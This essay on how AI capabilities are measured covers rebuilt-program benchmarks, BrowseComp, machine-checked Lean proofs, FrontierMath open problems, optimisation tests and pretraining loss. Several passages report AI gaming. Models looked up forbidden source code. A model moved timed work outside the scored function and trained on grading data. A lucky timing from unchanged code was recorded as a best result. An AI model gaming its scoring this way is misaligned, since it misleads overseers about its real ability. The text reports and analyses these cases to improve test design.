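From MirrorCode's visible tests, the agent can learn which features matter and when it has misunderstood something. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* recommends this kind of feedback. It also suggests weighting important functions more than obscure ones, or checking whether other software that depends on the program still works with the new version. As another remedy, an agent that starts with exactly what the solver gets could write the tests. Every test would then record behaviour that this agent had discovered from the same starting point, though the tests would miss any features it overlooked.

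Vetto put more work into *ProgramBench Vetted*, making 50 new tasks with the help of AI agents that look for unfair tests, leaked source code and ways to cheat. Human reviewers choose the original programs, settle ambiguous cases and make the final decision on each task. This brings back some of the human validation that planted solutions were supposed to replace. But the reviewers' job is easier than producing a human baseline, because they judge whether an agent could reasonably find a behaviour and do not have to rebuild the program.

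Designers of tests for AI agents have usually wanted people to complete each task unaided, to prove that it is possible without outside hints, but this is impractical for tasks that take months. One proposal is to accept success by people working with the latest AI models instead. If a machine can grade the task and the team sees only what the tested system will see, this proof is just as good, because a passing solution shows that the task is possible no matter who wrote it.

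However, a team's failure would not show that the task is impossible. If test makers kept only the tasks that such teams complete, they would again be filtering by solvability, this time at the level of people with current AI, and would lose the tasks that only the next generation of systems could do. They could instead keep the unsolved tasks and report them separately until a person or an AI system solves them. Partial results can also reduce the doubt about whether a task is solvable. For gotree, AI systems have already passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so only one is still in doubt.

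### BrowseComp: questions written backwards

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses the same method to test AI agents that search the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp's 1,266 questions as difficult to answer but says their short answers are easy to verify. The writer of a question starts with an obscure fact and lists clues that fit it. Each clue also fits many other things, but together they should leave only one answer.

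In one of OpenAI's examples, the task is to find a paper from a language-technology conference between 2018 and 2023 whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. Someone who already knows which paper it is can confirm both clues in a few minutes. For someone who doesn't, the only obvious method is to look up each paper's authors in turn. If there were 4,000 papers and each took three minutes, checking them all would take 200 hours.

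OpenAI had people attempt the BrowseComp questions without AI assistants and let them give up after two hours. They gave up on about 71% of the questions. Their answers to the rest matched the answer key about 86% of the time, so they answered about a quarter of all the questions correctly.

Some of the mismatches may be the testers' mistakes, and others may be errors in the answer key. A question writer knows that the intended answer fits the clues, but would have to do the search that makes the question hard to be sure that no other answer fits. If a second paper also fits, a system that gives it as the answer is marked wrong. The makers also checked that the AI models of the time could not answer the questions. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this check favours hard questions but also lets through questions with a wrong answer key.

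AI scores have since risen far above those of the human testers. R&D World (2026) lists June 2026 scores, including 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Several Mythos 5 agents working together reached 93.3%. If the answer key had been wrong every time it disagreed with a tester, and the same share of all its answers were wrong, even a perfect system would have scored only about 86%. The testers therefore probably made many of the errors, unless the systems found leaked answers on the web.

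These scores also show that AI systems can answer questions that people gave up on. Mythos 5, working as a single agent, scored 88.0%, so even if it answered all of the 29% of questions that the testers finished, it must also have answered about 83% of the rest. This is good evidence that it searches better than a person does in two hours, but weaker evidence that it has an ability people lack, because someone with 200 hours could also work through the conference papers.

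BrowseComp has little room left to measure further progress. At a score of 93.3%, only about 85 questions are still marked wrong, and some of their reference answers may be incorrect. But several Mythos 5 agents scored higher than one, so more searching could answer at least some of the questions the single agent failed.

### What a planted answer leaves unmeasured

These benchmarks can contain tasks that hardly anyone would attempt alone, and a test maker can add a larger program without first finding a person who could rebuild it. Grading the results costs almost nothing because it doesn't require an expert, but running the benchmarks can be expensive. One MirrorCode attempt took 19 days and cost $2,600, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses only 120 of BrowseComp's questions because the full set costs too much for many academic laboratories.

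Models can also copy an answer that already exists. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with internet access but still forbade the models to look up the source code. For the three stronger models, a majority of nine AI judges found cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly source code lookups. The judges disagreed so often that the researchers decided to block internet access for all models.

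A model without internet access may still remember a program from training. To see how much memory helped, Yang and colleagues made the models use a different programming language from the original program's. This lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, so the result was unclear. Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised them. AI systems rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Memory therefore does not seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped. Randomly chosen primes avoid the problem because no one has seen their product before.

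A system also gets no credit for improving on the program it rebuilds. Yang and colleagues treat the original as the complete specification, so a system that corrects one of its mistakes can fail a test. The tests do not measure speed, so a version that runs ten times faster than the original gets the same score as one that runs ten times slower. The people who wrote the original have already reached the highest possible score, though it may have taken them years. A success can show that a system works much faster than people or needs far fewer of them, but not that it can write a program that no team of people could.

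Factoring has no such limit. If a system factored a 600-digit product of two random primes, it would have done something that no known human method can do. But success would show only one narrow ability, and failure would be little evidence about the system's general ability, since the world's mathematicians would fail too. A puzzle made hard by hiding information may also be hard for reasons that have little to do with research.

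Researchers usually do not know whether the answer they are looking for exists, and they often have to decide which question is worth asking. In ProgramBench, the agent knows that a solution exists and can consult a program that always shows the right output. Four of the models spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running or inspecting that program. Scientists can run experiments, but the results are often noisy and slow to arrive, and no one can tell them which experiments the final test will include. BrowseComp tasks also have an existing answer, a fact that someone has already published. Mathematics can be graded mechanically without an existing answer, because a computer can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before.

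## Unsolved mathematics with machine-checked proofs

An open problem in mathematics is one that nobody has settled, so test makers who give such problems to an AI system don't know which can be solved and cannot remove the rest. A computer can confirm a solution only if the system writes its proof in a formal language.

### How a program checks a proof

Lean is the most popular formal language among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as both a programming language and a proof assistant, in which people write exact definitions, statements and proofs. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

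A formal proof includes the small steps that a textbook skips. One example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The two numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, for some whole numbers a and b, by the definition of "even". Their sum, 2a + 2b, equals 2(a + b) by the distributive law, and 2(a + b) is even by the same definition. Each step applies a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and a computer can check the step against that rule symbol by symbol.

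In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes this comparison. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that no proof counts until the kernel has checked it. Checking a proof doesn't require finding it or understanding its strategy. Similarly, someone who knows only how chess pieces move can confirm that a recorded game was legal without understanding either player's plan, even if the game lasted a million moves. An AI system can therefore search for a proof by any method, and people can know the proof is correct without reading it.

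But the kernel can have bugs. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), AI agents have become very good at finding them, and Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Users can reduce this risk by exporting a proof and running it through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

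A flaw in Lean's logic could get past every checker. To rule this out, the AI model Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, has no contradictions. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is slightly circular. For this circularity to let a false theorem through, the official kernel would have to miss a mistake in con-leche's proof, and that mistake would have to coincide with another in the proof con-leche was checking, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

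### FrontierMath and its open problems

FrontierMath began as a set of difficult mathematics questions with known answers, so, as on Humanity's Last Exam, a system could earn marks only for answers that somebody already knew. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant to be solvable only by top human experts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that models reached 94% by September, when he had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

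Epoch AI removed this limit in a second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. According to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, each problem must have no known solution and must come with a verifier, a program written for that problem that can check any proposed solution. According to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematician who contributes a problem must supply, among other things, an account of its history and significance, the verifier with test cases, and the exact wording to give the AI system. An editorial board of mathematicians helped Epoch AI choose the problems and judge how significant each one is.

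One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians believe that such grids exist for every multiple of four, but 668 was the smallest size for which nobody had found one. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, but a computer can check any one of them in a moment by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI had no solution when it set the problem, unlike the makers of tasks with a planted solution.

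Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem. In each attempt, the model can use web search and programming tools and write up to a million tokens (short pieces of text). According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution is added to the headline count only after it passes the verifier and a mathematician confirms it.

The first AI solution came in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the problem as a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to settle in several attempts. Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. But in July, Epoch AI dropped the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That judgment may well be right, but a problem can also look less important once a machine has solved it. If test makers keep removing solved problems for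 this reason, they will undercount what AI systems have done.

In August, Epoch AI marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a team of three people and Claude. The label is provisional, because the team may later report that people contributed important ideas. Another team solved a question about M23, a finite group, that same month. One of its members said that it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's, so Epoch AI credited the solution to humans. In September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for cases in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. Someone still has to find out who discovered a grid, even when a verifier can prove that it has the right properties.

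The need for a verifier also affects which problems are included, because a short program can easily check a grid or a counterexample, whereas a general theorem usually needs a proof. Greg Burnham, who leads the project, said in a podcast by Epoch AI that the main difficulty is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable. Even unsolved problems can turn out to be broken tasks. The benchmark had 50 problems in July 2026, not counting two that Epoch AI removed that month because their verifiers might not recognise correct solutions. Epoch AI later removed another problem because its answer might be too large for the verifier to check.

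### Unsolved questions without a verifier

Most unsolved questions outside mathematics have no verifier. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this in *UQ*, a benchmark of 500 questions that users had posted on Stack Exchange and nobody had answered. They used automatic rules, AI judges and human reviewers to select questions that were clear and seemed difficult. The lack of an answer is weaker evidence of difficulty than a failed attempt by specialists, because it may only mean that few people found the question interesting.

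AI models then screen each proposed answer for errors of fact and logic, on the theory that finding a fault is often easier than finding an answer. They can also try to reconstruct the question from the answer alone. If they arrive at a different question, the answer probably doesn't address the original one. Repeating the checks and requiring an answer to pass every time makes the screen stricter. The best model's answers passed for 15% of the questions. People then started to verify those answers and found that some were correct.

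Passing this screen is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than passing Lean. Suppose a model answers 25 of the 500 questions correctly, and the screen accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It would accept 20 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones, giving the model a pass rate of 13.5% when only 5% of its answers were correct. These rates are invented, but if correct answers are rare enough, most of the answers the screen accepts will be wrong. The screen is useful for deciding which answers experts should read first, but experts still have to judge whether those answers are correct.

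### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) says they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and a result took about three hours of computing on average.

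*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

| | Problems | Share of those given |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special case | about 100 | 2.5% |

Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, points out that the code did not always prove the paper's main result. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not even state the main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. People or other AI models have to criticise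 the arguments in the manuscripts without code.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. Writing it would probably have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel rejects a step with a wrong sign. But this was one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so it is weak evidence of how much safer the manuscripts with code are. Leech and colleagues add that 14 more papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

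### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a score

On an ordinary benchmark, a score of 9.3% would mean that the system failed more than 90% of the tasks it could have passed. Here, nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems can be settled by a proof of manageable length. If all of them can, the model found something on 9.3% of the solvable problems, but if only 500 can, it found something on 74% of them.

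The percentage also depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The same model will have a lower success rate on well-known problems that specialists have failed to solve for generations than on questions from the last pages of recent papers. There is no human baseline, because people have not attempted the 4,000 problems under the same conditions. Most mathematicians would presumably settle none of them in three hours.

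OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for two of the results, and one of these probably took far more computing than the average. It published prompts for only ten results, although an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to release the prompts, time and cost behind each result. Without this information, outsiders cannot repeat the test on another model.

Each of the 234 or so full solutions is still evidence of ability. The total is a minimum whether OpenAI tried 400 problems or 40,000, although more attempts would suggest a less reliable system. Counterexamples, the kind of result that suits a simple verifier, make up only 78 of the 372 results (21%), and most of the others prove or disprove something general.

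### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing strip at the edge of the region where zeros could lie.

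Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note without a conventional paper to accompany it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

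The Lean community certified it the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four conditions that it had to meet:

- The statement in Mathlib had to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code had to compile without errors, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
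- The theorem at the end of the code had to be exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof had to be valid. Lean's official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it.

The checkers read an exported file that could not run code, so a malicious program hidden among the 17 million lines could not have interfered. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work at the University of Waterloo and also listed the axioms behind the theorems. Anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding it as an axiom, but this proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

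On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the short version through six checkers, and all accepted it.

This is the clearest case so far of a result beyond anything people had achieved. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, so the evidence of its difficulty does not depend on a few reviewers' opinions. Loeffler and Stoll had also published a formal version of the statement more than a year before the proof, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude.

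Claude's share of the achievement is less clear. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Under Epoch AI's September rule, the result would probably count as "human + AI". The Lean code doesn't record who thought of what, so it can't rule out that Alpöge had the decisive idea and Claude did the labour. The October results make this less plausible, since most of them came from a single prompt with no specialist guiding the work. The best test would be to give the problem, without Alpöge's guidance, to a version of the same model that had never seen the proof.

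### What people still have to check

Lean can certify that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. A careless Lean version makes this claim for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

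On a benchmark, this mistake would create a task that no system could pass. A mistake that makes a statement trivial to prove is worse for anyone who wants to show high ability. For example, if the statement includes a condition that nothing satisfies, a system would get credit for solving a famous problem when it had proved nothing of interest.

An expert can find the mistake in the Fermat example within seconds, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines outside Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who had carefully checked all of them. Xena describes the proof itself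 as the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

This argument works for the classification because people had already proved it. An error in the definitions would probably have made the statement false, and the formal proof would then have failed. If nobody has proved a theorem before, a successful proof could just as well mean that the formal statement was too weak. The people who check the definitions therefore have a job like that of SWE-bench's reviewers, but they don't need to be able to solve the problem. Thousands of experts, for example, understand the Riemann hypothesis without having proved it.

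People also have to decide which problems are worth solving. Thomas Bloom, a member of Epoch AI's editorial board, comments in *About FrontierMath* that every problem in the benchmark interests at least some mathematicians, and that tastes differ too widely to expect more. A computer could generate millions of unproved statements that nobody cares about, and proving a thousand of them would show little about mathematical ability.

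Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader objection in September 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They regarded solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians valued hard problems partly because solving them usually required new ideas that others could learn and use.

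The Riemann proof supports this objection. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of AI models, but the guide still reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements without proving any of them outright. People knew the hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why in ordinary mathematical language. But the proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days, so AI systems may also speed up explaining it.

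The proof is still evidence that AI can help to settle a question that had defeated people, but the medallists' objection limits how far that evidence extends. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck made a related point about current models in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), saying that he solves a problem as part of a larger programme but "these models don't have broader agendas". A list of solved problems cannot show whether a system would have chosen good problems for itself.

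### Why failure sets no upper bound

When a system fails to solve an open problem, the problem may be impossible to solve. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, and others may have only proofs too long for any computer. Even if a short proof exists, the failure shows only that the system did not find, in the time it was given, a proof that no mathematician had found either. Four attempts of a million tokens each are a small effort compared with the years people have spent on some of these problems.

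Failures on many problems would be more informative if we knew how many of the problems were within reach. If each of 50 problems independently had a 10% chance of being within reach, a system that could solve every reachable problem would have a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of failing all 50. Failing all 50 would then be strong evidence that a system is less capable than that. If each problem had only a 1% chance of being within reach, the same system would have a 61% chance of failing all 50, and we would learn almost nothing from a complete failure. Nobody knows whether the true chance is closer to 10% or 1%.

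Once a conjecture is proved, earlier failures to prove it can no longer be explained by the conjecture being unprovable. We have known since November 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis can be proved, so an older model's failure to prove it can set a limit on that model's ability, at least with the effort and guidance it had. Test makers cannot repeat the comparison with new models, because the published proof will be in their training data.

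## Scores with no top mark: optimisation tasks and prediction loss

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a system that almost proves a theorem gets the same result as one that makes no progress. In an optimisation task, the system tries to improve something measurable, such as the running time of a program. If the original program takes 60 seconds, a version that takes 30 seconds scores 2×, and one that takes 0.1 seconds scores 600×.

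Test makers don't have to filter such tasks for solvability, because the original program is already a valid answer with a score of 1×. A task may still leave little room for improvement. Test makers don't need to know the best answer either. The best human result is one point on the scale, so a system that beats it scores higher than one that only matches it, unlike on the Remote Labor Index.

### RE-Bench

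METR published an early benchmark of this kind, RE-Bench, in November 2024. It consists of the seven machine-learning research problems that METR later reused for its time horizons. One is to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, and another is to write a fast routine for a graphics chip.

Each problem has a poor but working starting solution, worth 0 points, and a strong reference solution, worth 1 point. Where the goal is speed, RE-Bench compares the logarithms of the running times:

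score = log(starting time / new time) / log(starting time / reference time).

If the starting solution takes 400 seconds and the reference solution 100, a result of 200 seconds scores 0.5 and a result of 50 seconds scores 1.5.

METR had 61 human experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of these attempts, 82% improved on the starting solution and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. One agent wrote a chip routine that ran faster than any expert's.

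### Converting a speed-up into human hours

Anthropic used similar tests to check whether its models lacked abilities that they would probably need to speed up AI research dramatically. It set thresholds for each test by deciding which result was equivalent to a certain number of hours of human work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported these results for Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models:

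| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a chip routine (best result) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 4× = 1 hour, 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training (average) | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (highest score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
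| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour threshold for the chip routine and the forecast but not for the compiler, the only test in the table whose score can't exceed 100%.

Opus 4.6 sped up the chip routine 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, the same model achieved a 427-fold speedup, which raised its result from just below the eight-hour threshold to well above the 40-hour one. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a limit on the model's ability unless the testers have tried several scaffolds.

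The thresholds also show how quickly human progress slows down. Between one and eight hours, the expected speed-up grows 50-fold, but between eight and 40 hours it grows by only half. If the second trend continued, human time would rise with roughly the fourth power of the speed-up. Mythos Preview's 399× would then correspond to about 125 hours of human work and Opus 4.6's 427× to about 160 hours, so a 7% difference in speed would become a 30% difference in hours. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, and if the routine can't run much faster than 427×, people might never reach that figure. Above the highest threshold, we can still rank the systems by speed-up, but we can't reliably convert the speed-ups into human working time.

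Anthropic concluded that the whole set of tests "no longer provides evidence" that its models fall short of the abilities in question. In June, it still published Claude Mythos 5's results for comparison with earlier models but did not base its safety decision on them. By its September report on Claude Mythos 5.1, it had stopped running the tests. It now relies mainly on its employees' experience of working with a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 remains below the threshold for automated research.

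An open-ended score can therefore keep ranking models after it no longer sets an upper bound. In April, Anthropic left out the tests with a maximum score because they no longer separated recent models, while scores on the open-ended tests were still clearly improving. But a model that far exceeds a 40-hour threshold might still be unable to run a research project, because the tests cover only abilities that such a project probably requires.

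Comparing a system with many people gives more information than comparing it with a single threshold. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, to test models on a task that Dyno had already given to 57 people, whom Anthropic describes as coming from the leading edge of their field. Participants had two to three hours to study a small set of measurements of RNA sequences, predict how well other sequences would work, and design new ones to work as well as possible. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the models could not have memorised them. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of the human participants' scores, but below the best. Two months later, Mythos 5 matched the top performers. If a future model designs better sequences than all 57 people, its score will also show how much better the sequences are.

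### METR's experiment with two AI models

Anthropic's thresholds state how long a human is supposed to need to reach a given result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measured how AI changes the time people need. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

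Because everyone worked on the same script, nobody had to judge whether different projects were equally hard or know how fast the script could become. METR could use the same method with future models that find improvements no person would have found.

The figure of 1.8 compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps a participant compared with working alone. It also comes from a single script. The experiment counts only active human time, so an AI agent may do a lot of work while the participant is away from the desk.

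The measured speed-up can also depend on when the slower group stops making progress. If the participants with Opus 4.6 had found their last improvement after five hours, their eight-hour result would have been the same as their five-hour result, and the true speed-up would have been 5 / 4.4, or only about 1.1. Comparing the groups' results at several points during the eight hours would show whether this had happened.

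### Limits on improvement

A scale without a top mark can still have a limit, because every program needs some minimum time to do its work. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, including one second of reading data that cannot be shortened. One system cuts the other 99 seconds to one, for a total of two seconds and a score of 50×. Another cuts them to a tenth of a second, for a total of 1.1 seconds and a score of 91×. The second system made the improvable part ten times faster than the first did, but its score is less than twice as high. No system can score more than 100×, because reading the data still takes one second.

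Under Amdahl's law, if a share f of the original running time can't be reduced, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/f. Test makers can sometimes calculate such a limit from the speed of the hardware, but they often can't tell whether a clever method would avoid the slow step. When several strong systems get nearly the same score, they may all be close to the limit or have missed the same idea.

The size of an improvement also doesn't show what kind of idea produced it. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares AI models on a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Fable set the best result, with changes that included a different way of summarising image features. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also improved on their starting point, but mostly by cutting the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, a 7 to 14% reduction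 that requires little more than trying different values. A real discovery might save less time on another program.

### Exploiting the scoring program

A system can also raise its score without improving the program. Mythos Preview did this in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before on these tests. In the language-model training test, the scoring program timed one function. Mythos Preview moved the computation into another function that ran outside the timed period, so the timed function only had to look up the result. In the forecasting test, it found the grading data and trained its forecasting model on them.

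Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores and had people check every attempt that set a maximum score. People are therefore still needed at the end of the process to decide whether a result is valid. Nobody knows the highest legitimate score on an open-ended test, so a 400-fold speed-up could come from remarkable ability or from a trick, whereas a score above 100% on an ordinary test would immediately reveal a fault.

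Test makers can automate much of the checking. They can time the whole program from outside, compare its output with the original's on new inputs, and keep the grading data on a separate computer. Each of Mythos Preview's two tricks would have failed against one of these measures. But a reviewer who doesn't understand how a very fast program works may overlook a subtler trick.

Measuring a program repeatedly and keeping the best result can inflate its score, even when the program is genuine. In an example from Anthropic's internal use, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code. It noted a typical running time of about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded one lucky measurement of 7.473 as a new best. The recorded time was 1.4% lower even though the code had not changed.

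If the random variation follows a normal curve, the best of 160 runs will usually be about 2.7 standard deviations better than the average. An agent that does more runs will therefore tend to get a better record from the same code. The image-classifier comparison reduced this problem by averaging 200 runs of every solution. Such an average varies only about a fourteenth (1/√200) as much as a single run, so luck has little effect on it.

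### Work that has no obvious number

Even a score obtained without cheating measures only the part of the work that someone has expressed as a number. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In findings that Anthropic published in September, METR called the model's performance particularly impressive and markedly better than that of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. But the model performed below expert level on two tests that required more judgement, an open-ended research report and the assessment of conceptual arguments.

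Practice may explain part of the difference. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically on tasks like the speedrun. Automatically scored tasks are the most convenient tests for very high ability, but they are also the easiest to train for, because a company can use the score to decide which attempts to reward.

METR also pointed out that much AI research provides less feedback than such a contest. A researcher may have to choose between two experiments that each take weeks, without a score to show which was better. METR (2026) relied mainly on the same contest when it judged Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The result is good evidence of progress on tasks with clear scores, but a model can make such progress without choosing better research questions.

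### Pretraining loss

Nobody has to write tasks to measure pretraining loss, the error that a language model makes when it predicts text it has not seen. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. The loss on a text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69, and if it always gives it 90%, its loss is 0.11. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens.

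The text itself is the answer key, so no expert has to supply one or judge whether the text is predictable. Prediction loss has a lower limit, because no reader can predict some text, such as a random password. Nobody knows exactly what this limit is for ordinary text or code.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data. The two are equivalent because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so a model that predicts a text better can compress it into a smaller file.

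Pachocki also published OpenAI's own record of prediction loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The lines show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

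OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model trained around March 2026. Several larger training runs could have followed quickly because the necessary computers were already available. This would explain the flat stretch and the sudden fall without any lasting acceleration. Future models will help settle the question, because a backlog of old research eventually runs out.

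The measurement may also distort the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If a model's total error on a passage is 250, its loss is 1.0 per token when the old tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, but 1.25 when the new one divides it into 200. The model would look worse although it predicted the passage equally well. An uncorrected change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it can't explain a fall among later models that all use the new tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

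### Why a lower loss is not a measure of ability

Pretraining is only part of how companies make a model capable. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss record in response to Pachocki. Kaplan considers loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that it does not depend on the second stage.

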